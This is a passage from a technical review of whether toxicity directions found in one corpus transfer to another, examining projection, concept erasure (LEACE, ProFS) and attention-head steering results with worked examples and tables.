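Perplexity on Wikipedia can miss damage to other text, and this risk is especially high for conditional methods such as DSAS. A method that steers only in toxic contexts will hardly act on encyclopedia articles, even if it badly garbles the model's replies to abuse. In a demonstration that used bananas in place of toxicity, DSAS left an unrelated story intact. But at double strength, the model responded to a prompt about a monkey eating bananas with disjointed text about a numbered file. One example doesn't show how often this happens,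 but Wikipedia perplexity would miss the problem even if it were common.

Perplexity computed on the output itself avoids this gap but depends on the model that computes it. When the judge was a larger model from the same family as the model being tested, Llama's unmodified continuations had a lower perplexity than Qwen's (3.54 against 4.28). When Saglam and Kalogerias used Qwen3-14B to judge both, Llama's had the higher perplexity (4.46 against 4.09). Perplexities are therefore comparable only if the same model computed them on outputs for the same prompts.

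## Does a toxic subspace found in one corpus fit the sentences of another?

Testing a model's internal vectors avoids the complications that prompts, sampling settings and refusals introduce into tests on generated text. Wang and colleagues ran such a test with three corpora: the Wikipedia comments, Civil Comments and the full sentences behind RealToxicityPrompts. They derived a toxic subspace from each corpus, removed it from BERT's vectors for sentences in the other two, and counted how many sentences a classifier still labelled toxic. The counts fell by between 80 and almost 100 per cent. They concluded that a single low-dimensional subspace underlies toxicity in all three corpora, but much of that drop could have happened without a shared subspace.

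### From masked words to seven directions

These corpora contain no civil versions of their toxic sentences, so Wang and colleagues compared each toxic sentence with a masked copy of itself. A program tries masking each word in turn, scores every resulting version with a classifier, and keeps the one with the lowest probability of being toxic. It repeats this until the probability falls below 0.25. In "You're a complete idiot if that's what you think", the program masks only "idiot".

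BERT turns the original sentence into a vector $w_t$ and the masked sentence into a vector $w_{nt}$, and their difference is $d = w_t - w_{nt}$. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which thousands of such differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The researchers kept 32 directions and selected seven as the toxic subspace.

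The projection removes a toxic sentence's whole component along each chosen direction, so the selection rule favours directions along which that component is close to the component of the difference $d$. For a unit vector $u$, $u\cdot w_t$ equals $u\cdot d$ exactly when $u\cdot w_{nt} = 0$. Ideally, then, masked sentences have a zero component along the direction and toxic sentences have a nonzero one. The rule was enough for the Wikipedia corpus, but for the other two, the researchers had to choose some directions by trial and error on validation sentences.

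The projection itself follows from one requirement. To remove $u$ from a vector $x$, subtract the multiple $au$ that leaves nothing along $u$:

$$u\cdot(x - au) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a = u\cdot x \;\Rightarrow\; x' = x - (u\cdot x)\,u$$

The second step uses $u\cdot u = 1$. With $x = (5, 0)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, $u\cdot x$ is 3 and the result is $(3.2, -2.4)$, which has no component along $u$. For $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$, the same subtraction happens once for each:

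$$x' = x - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i\cdot x)\,u_i = (I - UU^\top)\,x$$

### The counts before and after

For each corpus, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on BERT's vectors and set aside 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless sentences. The table's last column gives the transfer ratio, which is the reduction achieved with another corpus as the source divided by the reduction achieved with the test corpus's own data. The cosine similarity is between the vectors before and after the projection.

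| Test corpus | Source of the subspace | Toxic sentences flagged | Harmless sentences flagged | Accuracy | Cosine similarity | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 834 | 300 | 0.767 | | |
| | Civil Comments | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | | 1 |
| | Wikipedia | 3 | 0 | 0.502 | 0.734 | 1.00 |
| | RealToxicityPrompts | 42 | 13 | 0.515 | 0.681 | 0.95 |
| Wikipedia | None | 867 | 134 | 0.867 | | |
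| | Wikipedia | 14 | 6 | 0.504 | | 1 |
| | Civil Comments | 1 | 0 | 0.501 | 0.801 | 1.02 |
| | RealToxicityPrompts | 170 | 23 | 0.574 | 0.712 | 0.82 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | None | 890 | 216 | 0.837 | | |
| | RealToxicityPrompts | 98 | 22 | 0.538 | | 1 |
| | Civil Comments | about 29 | 3 | 0.513 | 0.806 | 1.09 |
| | Wikipedia | 37 | 4 | 0.516 | 0.767 | 1.08 |

The figure of about 29 is calculated from the accuracy of 0.513. The 0.504 for the Wikipedia subspace on its own corpus is calculated from the counts, although the study prints 0.557. The ratios assume that each test corpus kept its own classifier throughout, as the set-up suggests.

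By this measure, the subspaces transfer nearly perfectly between corpora. On RealToxicityPrompts, the subspaces found in the other two corpora even did better than the one found in RealToxicityPrompts itself. The quality of the source seems to have mattered more than its match with the test corpus. RealToxicityPrompts gave the weakest subspace on all three corpora, and it supplied the fewest vectors (4,992, compared with 10,682 from Civil Comments).

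### What a fixed classifier can miss

These classifiers had an accuracy of 0.5 because they labelled nearly every sentence non-toxic, which is correct for half of them, rather than because they were guessing. On Civil Comments, this eliminated the 300 false alarms but also the 834 correct detections.

This can happen even when the projection removes nothing to do with toxicity. Suppose toxic sentences lie at (10, 1) and harmless ones at (10, −1), and a classifier labels a sentence toxic if $0.5x_1 + x_2 - 5$ is positive. Toxic sentences score 1 and harmless ones −1, so the classifier is always right. The first coordinate is the same for every sentence, so it carries no information about toxicity. But projecting it out moves the sentences to (0, 1) and (0, −1), where they score −4 and −6, so the classifier labels them all non-toxic and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. A new classifier trained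 on the altered vectors would be right every time.

Wang and colleagues never trained a new classifier on the altered vectors, but their analysis of the Wikipedia components suggests that this kind of shift occurred. Before any removal, the classifier labelled 1,001 of the 2,000 sentences toxic. Removing the fourth component alone cut this to 183, but removing the fifth alone raised it to 1,978. Accuracy after removing the fifth must also have been about 0.5, so accuracy near that level does not by itself show detoxification.

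The cosine similarities support the same conclusion. After an orthogonal projection, the cosine between the old and new vectors equals the share of the length that remains, so values from 0.68 to 0.81 mean the projection removed roughly 35 to 54 per cent of the squared length. Removing seven random directions from the standard version of BERT, which has 768 dimensions, would remove about 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues take the similarities as a sign that sentences largely keep their meaning, but masking the toxic words left much higher similarities, averaging 0.94 to 0.97.

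Harmless sentences changed about as much as toxic ones. When the subspace came from Civil Comments and the test sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, average similarity was 0.81 for the toxic sentences and, by subtraction, 0.80 for the harmless ones. A component that measured only toxicity should have been much smaller in harmless text.

The study's error measure compares the component that the projection subtracts with the true difference between the toxic and the masked sentence, relative to the size of that difference. The three subspaces gave errors of 1.49, 1.71 and 2.35, all worse than subtracting nothing, which would give an error of 1. The subspaces probably contain a large component that BERT gives to all sentences, as well as whatever they capture of toxicity. Removing that shared component would push sentences from any corpus across a fixed threshold.

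A control would help to separate the two effects. *LEACE* (2023), a study of how to remove a concept from a model's vectors, compares each removal with the removal of a random subspace of the same size. Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. For the toxic subspace, a random control would be too weak, because random directions hardly touch the shared component. A fairer control would be to project out the average vector of all sentences, toxic and harmless, and count how many toxic predictions remain.

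### Three corpora that were already alike

Even a perfect measurement would have covered a narrow range of toxicity. The two Jigsaw corpora define toxicity in nearly the same way, and RealToxicityPrompts's labels come from Jigsaw's Perspective, so the labels in all three originate with Jigsaw. The study included no corpus built around hate speech without slurs, such as ToxiGen, and none whose definition requires the target to be a group.

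The masking made the corpora more alike. Wang and colleagues chose the words to mask in all three corpora with one classifier, trained on the Wikipedia labels. The classifier was a reasonable choice, with an accuracy of 0.95 on Wikipedia and about 0.90 on the others. But the "Civil Comments subspace" is a subspace of the words in Civil Comments that a Wikipedia-trained classifier classifies as toxic.

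The researchers also removed doubtful cases to reduce noise. From RealToxicityPrompts they kept only sentences with a Perspective score below 0.3 or above 0.7. From Civil Comments they kept only comments that either more than 75 per cent of raters or none had found toxic. They then discarded toxic examples to which a classifier gave a probability below 0.8. This filtering does reduce noise, but it also removes the cases on which definitions of toxicity disagree. A comment that a third of raters found toxic might count as hate under one definition and as fair criticism under another. A subspace that handles only clear cases can therefore look universal, because the filter removed the sentences on which it would probably fail.

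Masking single words also favours explicit toxicity. It works well on "like father like scum", but a politely worded claim that some ethnic group is less intelligent has no single offending word, so the program would have to mask much of the claim. The study discards examples whose similarity to the original begins to fall, so these sentences either are removed or contribute a difference that reflects their subject as much as their hostility.

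A classifier trained on one corpus can do worse on another when more of the abuse is implicit. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a classifier on the Wikipedia comments and tested it on two sets of tweets about Asian people and COVID-19. The AUC was 0.74 on the set where 85 per cent of the abuse was explicit, and 0.64 on the set where 8 per cent was. The classifier missed, for example, the claim that the virus was a biological attack by China.

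Vocabulary explains part of the difference. Nejadgholi and colleagues listed the 100 most frequent words in the abusive texts of each corpus. The Wikipedia list shared 37 words with the Founta list, and about 30 per cent of these were profane or hateful. It shared only 15 with the list from the mostly implicit set, all ordinary words such as "people" and "want". A subspace that mainly encodes swear words would transfer easily between Wikipedia and Founta but would probably be of little use for the implicit tweets.

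There is little direct evidence on implicit toxicity. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports an attempt to find a toxic direction with ToxiGen, using the difference between the average activations for toxic and harmless statements. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing outright, but the model still did not write toxic text, and the researchers found no direction they considered valid. The model's safety training could explain this result just as well as some property of implicit toxicity.

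Wang and colleagues show that a linear classifier for any of these three corpora relies on directions that lie partly inside the subspaces from the other two. Some of that overlap probably has to do with insults and profanity, but the experiment can't show how much, or whether the overlap extends to corpora that define toxicity differently.

### When two directions only partly agree

Whether a subspace "fits" another corpus is also a matter of degree. Suppose that $u$ is the toxic direction from the source corpus, $v$ is the one from the test corpus, both have length 1, and the angle between them is $\theta$. Their cosine is then $u\cdot v = \cos\theta$. Projecting out $u$ leaves

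$$v' = v - (\cos\theta)\,u, \qquad \|v'\|^2 = 1 - 2\cos^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$$

so a share $\sin\theta$ of the test corpus's direction survives. Steering behaves differently. Subtracting $\alpha u$ from an activation changes its component along $v$ by $-\alpha\cos\theta$.

| Angle | Share of $v$ left after projection | Effect of steering along $v$, relative to $v$ itself |
|---|---|---|
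| 0° | 0% | 100% |
| 30° | 50% | 87% |
| 45° | 71% | 71% |
| 60° | 87% | 50% |
| 90° | 100% | 0% |
| 120° | 87% | −50% |

A small mismatch between the two corpora's toxicity directions weakens projection much more than steering. At 30°, steering keeps most of its effect, but half of the second corpus's toxicity direction survives projection. At 60°, doubling the steering strength restores the lost effect, but it also doubles the push of $\alpha\sin\theta$ in directions unrelated to the second corpus's toxicity. Projection cannot be strengthened in this way, because applying it again changes nothing. However, it removes the component along a line regardless of sign, so it never pushes an activation further along $v$, whereas at angles above 90°, steering away from toxicity in one corpus steers towards it in the other.

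A new classifier can still detect toxicity from the share that survives projection. Suppose that the means of the toxic and harmless sentences in the test corpus lie three standard deviations apart along $v$, with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. The best linear classifier then has an AUC of 0.98. Projecting out a direction at 60° to $v$ leaves the means 2.6 standard deviations apart and barely lowers the AUC, to 0.97. At 30°, the AUC is still 0.86.

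For a subspace with perpendicular directions $u_1$ to $u_k$, the surviving share is

$$\sqrt{1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i\cdot v)^2}$$

Removing seven orthogonal directions that each have a cosine of only 0.3 with $v$, an angle of about 73°, would leave 61 per cent of the length of $v$. A seven-dimensional subspace can therefore remove a good deal of a direction from another corpus even if none of the seven directions is close to it.

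Wang and colleagues don't report the angles between their three subspaces. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports such a comparison for a different concept, using a separate probe trained on each of 16 datasets. The probes' weight vectors were closely aligned for datasets from the same benchmark and moderately aligned across benchmarks.

The nearest equivalent for toxicity compares categories. *DAPI* (2025) reports an average cosine of about 0.36 (an angle of 69°) between probe vectors for different types of toxicity, and nearly 0.76 (41°) between those for insults and obscenity. Projecting out the insult direction would leave about 65 per cent of the obscenity vector's length, and for an average pair of categories 93 per cent would remain.

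A low cosine between vectors from two corpora, though, suggests a difference between the corpora only if it is lower than the cosine between vectors from two halves of a single corpus. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained probes on separate samples of 500 responses to comments from one corpus, Civil Comments, and even these probes had low cosines with one another. With so few examples and over a thousand numbers in each vector, many different weightings separate the two classes about equally well. If the samples had come from two corpora, equally low cosines would have looked like evidence of two kinds of toxicity.

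Even a single corpus may not yield one toxicity direction for a whole model. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found cosines below 0.5 between the toxicity probes of most pairs of layers. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, found nearly identical directions in some neighbouring layers of two other models and much lower similarity elsewhere. They argue for a global subspace that combines several directions. As evidence, they added 100 times a middle-layer direction to the average activations of the first and last layers, and the words most closely associated with the results were swear words. But that direction alone corresponded to swear words, so adding so much of it would probably produce them whatever the layer encoded.

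### What another probe can recover

Researchers studying gender in word vectors ran into the fixed-classifier problem earlier. A popular method removed the "she"–"he" direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender bias and trained a new classifier on the altered vectors of 1,000 of them. It predicted the original bias of the other 4,000 with 88.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.3 per cent before the removal. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

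One response is to keep removing directions. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to detect gender, projected out the direction it used, and repeated this with new classifiers for 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network, which can also use nonlinear patterns, still reached 85.0 per cent. They inferred that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, which would make seven directions for toxicity look far too few.

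But the number of rounds doesn't reliably indicate the number of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved comparable protection against linear classifiers by projecting out a single direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. *LEACE* shows that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess on any convex loss, including the usual ones for training a probe, exactly when all classes have the same average vector. Replacing every example with the average of its class never raises a linear classifier's expected convex loss. If the averages are equal, this replacement makes every example identical, so the classifier can't beat a constant guess.

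The method in *LEACE* finds the smallest change to the vectors that meets this condition:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

Here $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. This method accounts for correlations between features, so it generally preserves more of the original vectors than an orthogonal projection does.

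The theorem implies that projecting out a subspace derived from corpus A blocks every linear classifier on corpus B only if $\delta_B$, the difference between B's toxic and harmless averages, lies entirely inside that subspace. A researcher could test this by removing A's subspace from B's sentences, training a new classifier on some of them and applying it to the rest. An AUC near 0.5 would be much stronger evidence of a shared subspace than a fixed classifier's failure to detect toxicity, and intermediate values would show how much of B's toxicity lies outside A's subspace.

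Wehner and Fritz trained new probes after detoxifying Gemma-3-1B, although they used further training with DPO instead of projection. The training reduced toxic replies from 23 per cent to between 11 and 15. The new probes still distinguished the activations behind toxic replies from those behind harmless ones, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.99. The exact values are uncertain because they come from a single training run with 100 test prompts, but the results show that a model can write less toxic text while its activations still encode toxicity.

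An AUC of 0.5 for a new linear probe would not prove that the toxicity information is gone either. Suppose toxic sentences lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so they already meet the condition in *LEACE* and the method would remove nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is positive for every toxic sentence and negative for every harmless one. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) illustrates the same weakness with two groups of two points. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they could use information that no linear probe detects.

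Removing nonlinear information is much harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls it largely an open problem, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) finds that earlier methods give only limited guarantees. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports better protection against nonlinear classifiers, but the vectors become measurably less useful for other tasks.

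*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the linear guarantee holds for the data used to calculate the projection. It does not automatically hold for new data, let alone another corpus. It also applies to the data as a whole, not necessarily to each group within it. When He, Li and colleagues applied the method from *LEACE* to the vectors of chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

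The same thing could happen if a researcher pooled two corpora to derive a common toxic subspace. Toxic comments on news sites might address the reader more often than harmless ones do, while hate speech might do so less often because it is often about a group. If the two differences are equal in size, they cancel in the pool, and the common subspace omits a direction that still reveals toxicity within each corpus. He et al. solve the equivalent problem for X-rays by equalising the averages within each diagnosis. For toxicity, the averages could be equalised within each corpus, but that would not guarantee that the subspace fits a corpus left out of the calculation.

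## Does a direction taken from one corpus make generated text less toxic on another?

A vector derived from one corpus can make a model's output less toxic on another. In the most direct test so far, a vector from a different corpus sometimes reduced toxicity about as much as one from the test corpus, but in other settings it had half the effect or none. Several older results also look like transfer between corpora, although nearly all the labels they rely on come from Jigsaw.

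### A probe trained on Wikipedia comments

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a linear probe to separate toxic from harmless comments in Jigsaw's Wikipedia corpus. The probe's input was GPT-2 medium's last-layer activations, averaged over all tokens, and it correctly classified about 94 per cent of held-out comments. Its weights form a vector as long as the activations (1,024 numbers), so they can serve as a toxic direction.

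The probe also helped the researchers find vectors inside GPT-2 that promote toxic words. Each layer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the activations:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i v_i$$

The weight $m_i$ depends on the input, while the vector $v_i$ is fixed. If $e_w$ is the vector that the model uses for token $w$, adding $m_i v_i$ multiplies that token's score by $\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i)$ before the model rescales the scores into probabilities. With $m_i = 2$ and $e_w \cdot v_i = 0.5$, this factor is about 2.7. Lee and colleagues picked the 128 fixed vectors most similar to the probe. The examples they list from these 128 mostly promote swear words, insults or sexual terms. Lee and colleagues then summarised all 128 with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions in a set of vectors.

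To check that these vectors affect generation, they subtracted a multiple of one vector at a time from the last layer's activations while GPT-2 continued the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They chose the multiple so that perplexity was close to that of a GPT-2 trained with DPO. They scored the output's toxicity with Perspective.

| Intervention | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
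| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe vector | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Subtract the MLP vector most similar to the probe | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtract the main SVD direction | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

A direction found in discussions among Wikipedia editors lowered toxicity by 46 per cent on sentence fragments from the wider web, but modestly increased perplexity.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the test on four models, using a new Jigsaw probe for each and scoring the output with Detoxify. The last column is calculated from the logarithm of perplexity, which they report.

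| Model | No intervention | Probe vector subtracted | DPO | Rise in perplexity with the probe vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 118% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 148% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 60% |

The probe vector reduced toxicity in every model, by 31 to 47 per cent. Yang and colleagues say they chose the vector's strength to preserve language quality, but perplexity more than doubled in Llama and Gemma. Some of the reduction in toxicity in those two models may therefore result from worse language quality.

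### The three steps of ProFS

ProFS, the weight edit by Uppaal and colleagues introduced at the start, derives its directions from pairs of toxic and harmless texts instead of a probe. The activations of the toxic and harmless texts in pair $i$ are $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$, respectively. Stacked as rows, they form the matrices $X^+$ and $X^-$, whose difference is $T^0 = X^+ - X^-$. The method then takes three steps at each layer it edits.

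It begins by removing whatever lies along the average harmless vector $\mu$, so that the edit spares frequent tokens:

$$T = T^0\Big(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\|\mu\|^2}\Big)$$

Next, SVD finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which the rows of $T$ are largest. The top $k$ of them define the toxic subspace:

$$P_{\text{toxic}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j v_j^\top$$

Finally, the method projects this subspace out of the weight matrix that holds the layer's fixed MLP vectors, $W \leftarrow (I - P_{\text{toxic}})W$. After the edit, these MLP blocks can no longer add anything along the removed directions, but attention heads still can.

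For GPT-2 medium, Uppaal and colleagues used $k = 2$. In one layer, the tokens closest to the leading direction were strong swear words, and those closest to the second were milder ones such as "damn" and "stupid". The third and fourth directions were closest to words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization", which have more to do with topic. The GPT-2 edit therefore seems to remove mainly profanity, and it needs few examples. Five pairs lowered toxicity from 48.0 to 40.7 per cent, 50 pairs to 30.6 and 500 pairs to 26.8. With 500 pairs, DPO lowered it only to 37.6.

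The choice of layers mattered more than the number of pairs. The 26.8 per cent figure comes from editing layers 15 to 24. The same procedure in layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6 per cent, so a direction that separates toxic from harmless text in an early layer is not necessarily safe to remove there.

### Wrong labels and different definitions

Mislabelled pairs have little effect on ProFS. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and harmless labels in half of the 500 pairs, toxicity after the edit rose only from 26.8 to 28.2 per cent. With the same swaps, toxicity after DPO was 51.4 per cent, higher than with no training.

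The reason lies in the SVD. The directions it finds in $T$ are the eigenvectors of

$$T^\top T = \sum_i t_i t_i^\top$$

where $t_i$ is the difference for pair $i$. Swapping the labels turns $t_i$ into $-t_i$, and $(-t_i)(-t_i)^\top = t_i t_i^\top$, so the sum stays the same.

Take two pairs with differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 9 & -3\\ -3 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 18 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

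and the leading direction is (1, 0). If somebody mislabels the other pair, its difference becomes (−3, 1), which gives the same matrix and the same direction. The average difference, which most steering methods use, changes from (3, 0) to (0, 1), a right angle away. More generally, if a random share $f$ of the labels is wrong, the average difference shrinks by a factor of about $1 - 2f$. It vanishes when half are wrong and reverses beyond that.

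The result for ProFS is exact only if $\mu$ stays fixed. Swapping labels changes $\mu$, because the method computes it from the texts labelled harmless, which then include some toxic ones. In GPT-2, the toxic and harmless averages point in almost the same direction, so this change hardly affects the result.

Robustness to swapped labels doesn't extend to a corpus with another definition of toxicity. Swapping the labels in a pair doesn't change its texts, so their difference still lies along the same line between abusive and harmless. In a corpus of coded hate speech, the pairs are different and their differences may lie along another line. Suppose half the pairs in the source corpus involve profanity and have a difference of (4, 0), while the other half involve polite hostility to a group and have a difference of (0, 2). The squared lengths are 16 and 4, so the leading direction is (1, 0).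 With $k = 1$, the edit removes the profanity but leaves the polite hostility, even though the source corpus includes both and every label is correct.

ProFS also produces the same edit under two definitions that disagree about which text in a pair is toxic, so it makes little use of the labels beyond the pairing. If the toxic texts are also more informal, it may well remove informality too.

### One probe behind the whole chain

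Uppaal and colleagues took their pairs from Lee and colleagues, who had made 24,576 of them for DPO training. Uppaal and colleagues describe the harmless texts as extracts from Wikipedia, but Lee and colleagues say that GPT-2 generated them as continuations of Wikipedia sentences. For the toxic continuations, Lee and colleagues used PPLM to push the text towards toxicity, with their own Jigsaw probe as the classifier.

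Every stage of the ProFS result therefore depends on Jigsaw's labels. The probe used to shape the toxic half of the source corpus was trained on them. Perspective, Jigsaw's own classifier, was used to help select the test prompts, and Detoxify, the scorer, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data. The DPO models in both mechanistic studies were trained on the same pairs. Lee and colleagues' steering experiment also depends on Jigsaw, but in fewer steps. It used Jigsaw comments as the source corpus and Perspective to select prompts and score the output.

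These experiments show transfer between different kinds of text, since Wikipedia discussions and encyclopedic continuations have little in common with half-sentences from web pages linked on Reddit. But while $P(x)$ changes a great deal between source and test, $P(y \mid x)$ hardly changes, so the experiments are weak evidence about transfer to a corpus such as Implicit Hate. The results also don't include the performance of a direction taken from RealToxicityPrompts itself, which is needed to compute a transfer ratio.

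### Steering with vectors from ToxiGen

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, come closest to a proper test. They computed steering vectors from ToxiGen and applied them on Implicit Hate and ParaDetox. They also report results for vectors computed from those two corpora.

Their method steers attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. The models in the study have roughly 1,000 heads each, and the method selects only a few dozen at most. An older technique, inference-time intervention (ITI), selects the heads whose output best allows a probe to recognise toxicity. Such heads may merely reflect toxicity without contributing to it. Wang, Chen and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a feature $Z$ of the head's output is both necessary and sufficient for the label $Y$:

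$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z = z) = y,\; Y(Z \neq z) \neq y\big)$$

Here $Y(Z = z)$ is the label the text would have if the feature took the value $z$. If 30 of 100 texts would be toxic only with the feature, 20 would be toxic either way and 50 would never be toxic, the PNS is 0.3. Nobody can observe the same text with and without the feature, so the researchers use a linear model to compute a lower bound on the PNS. The linear model also includes 32 numbers from an autoencoder, a network that compresses data, to account for what the heads have in common, such as topic and style. The researchers do not claim to have identified the model's full causal structure.

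For each selected head, the steering vector is the average difference between harmless and toxic texts, and the method adds it to the head's output $z$ during generation:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\sigma\, v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z(x_i^{\text{harmless}}) - z(x_i^{\text{toxic}})\big)$$

The factor $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

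ToxiGen and Implicit Hate contain no matched pairs, so the researchers asked Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to write a toxic and a polite paraphrase of each sentence. Their results for "ToxiGen" and "Implicit Hate" are for these paraphrases. ParaDetox already includes civil rewrites written by people. The models continue the texts, and Detoxify scores the continuations for toxicity.

Average toxicity fell by 10 to 49 per cent for all four models on all three corpora when the vectors came from the test corpus itself. It was also lower than with ITI in all twelve comparisons. For both methods, half of the data was used to find heads and vectors and the other half for testing, then the halves were swapped and the results averaged.

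### The transfer ratio

The raw score with a foreign vector says little by itself, because some models respond weakly to any steering. The transfer ratio from the previous section corrects for this:

$$R = \frac{T_{\text{unsteered}} - T_{\text{foreign}}}{T_{\text{unsteered}} - T_{\text{own}}}$$

A negative value means that the foreign vector made matters worse. For LLaMA-3-8B on Implicit Hate, with 36 heads and a strength of 5, the unsteered score is 0.2985. The corpus's own vector gives 0.2142 and the ToxiGen vector 0.2163, so

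$$R = \frac{0.2985 - 0.2163}{0.2985 - 0.2142} = \frac{0.0822}{0.0843} = 0.98$$

The number of heads and the strength must be the same for both vectors. The study reports eight comparisons that meet this condition.

| Model and test corpus | Heads, strength | Unsteered | Own vector | ToxiGen vector | Transfer ratio | Perplexity, own and ToxiGen vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Implicit Hate | 36, 5 | 0.2985 | 0.2142 | 0.2163 | 0.98 | 17.0, 15.1 |
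| LLaMA, Implicit Hate | 18, 5 | 0.2985 | 0.2630 | 0.2758 | 0.64 | 13.3, 12.2 |
| Mistral, Implicit Hate | 18, 2 | 0.2361 | 0.1787 | 0.1825 | 0.93 | 12.6, 12.6 |
| Mistral, Implicit Hate | 10, 2 | 0.2361 | 0.1905 | 0.2005 | 0.78 | 13.8, 13.6 |
| LLaMA, ParaDetox | 36, 5 | 0.4751 | 0.3644 | 0.3634 | 1.01 | 13.4, 13.8 |
| LLaMA, ParaDetox | 18, 10 | 0.4751 | 0.2975 | 0.2993 | 0.99 | 14.5, 15.0 |
| Mistral, ParaDetox | 5, 5 | 0.3102 | 0.2477 | 0.2804 | 0.48 | 10.5, 9.5 |
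| Mistral, ParaDetox | 10, 5 | 0.3102 | 0.3058 | 0.3102 | 0 | 9.4, 9.3 |

The most impressive results are for LLaMA on ParaDetox, where the ToxiGen vector did as well as ParaDetox's own with both five and ten heads, even though ToxiGen's toxic statements are about minority groups and ParaDetox identifies toxicity by vulgar wording. On the same corpus, Mistral got less than half the benefit with five heads and none with ten.

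The zero in the last row is almost meaningless, because ParaDetox's own vector lowered toxicity by only 0.0044 at that setting. Mistral responded erratically to steering. On ParaDetox, the ParaDetox vector worked with five heads, barely worked with ten, and with 18 lowered toxicity to 0.05 while perplexity rose from 9 to 72. In the other row for Mistral with ten heads, the toxicity score and perplexity with the ToxiGen vector are identical to those for LLaMA on ToxiGen at a different setting, so one pair may be a copying error.

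Two vectors applied at the same strength can also change the model by different amounts. For Mistral with five heads, ParaDetox's own vector raised perplexity from 9.4 to 10.5, while the ToxiGen vector left it almost unchanged. The ToxiGen vector may have been just as suitable but too weak, and a comparison at equal perplexity would have shown whether more strength closed the gap.

### How much the ratios can bear

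The transfer ratio divides one small difference by another, and both depend on the unsteered score. The study reports a spread of 0.019 for LLaMA's unsteered score on Implicit Hate. Shifting that score alone by up to 0.019 in either direction moves the ratio for 18 heads from 0.64 to between 0.22 and 0.77, while the ratio for 36 heads stays at 0.97 or 0.98. For Mistral on ParaDetox with five heads, the spread is 0.035 and the ratio ranges from −0.18 to 0.66. The apparent decline from 36 to 18 heads could therefore be mostly noise, but this error barely affects the values near 1. The study reports no spread for scores obtained with vectors from another corpus.

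Relying on a single scorer is a deeper problem. With Detoxify, each ratio measures transfer for toxicity as Jigsaw's annotators understood it, which can make a foreign vector look better than it is. In an invented example, a model produces 100 explicitly and 100 implicitly toxic outputs. The corpus's own vector reduces each kind to 60, while a foreign vector reduces only the explicit kind to 60. The foreign vector removes 40 toxic outputs and the corpus's own removes 80, so the true transfer ratio is 0.5. A scorer that flags 90 per cent of explicit and 20 per cent of implicit cases, like the profanity-focused one described earlier, would flag 110 outputs without steering, 66 with the corpus's own vector and 74 with the foreign one. The measured ratio would be 36/44, or 0.82.

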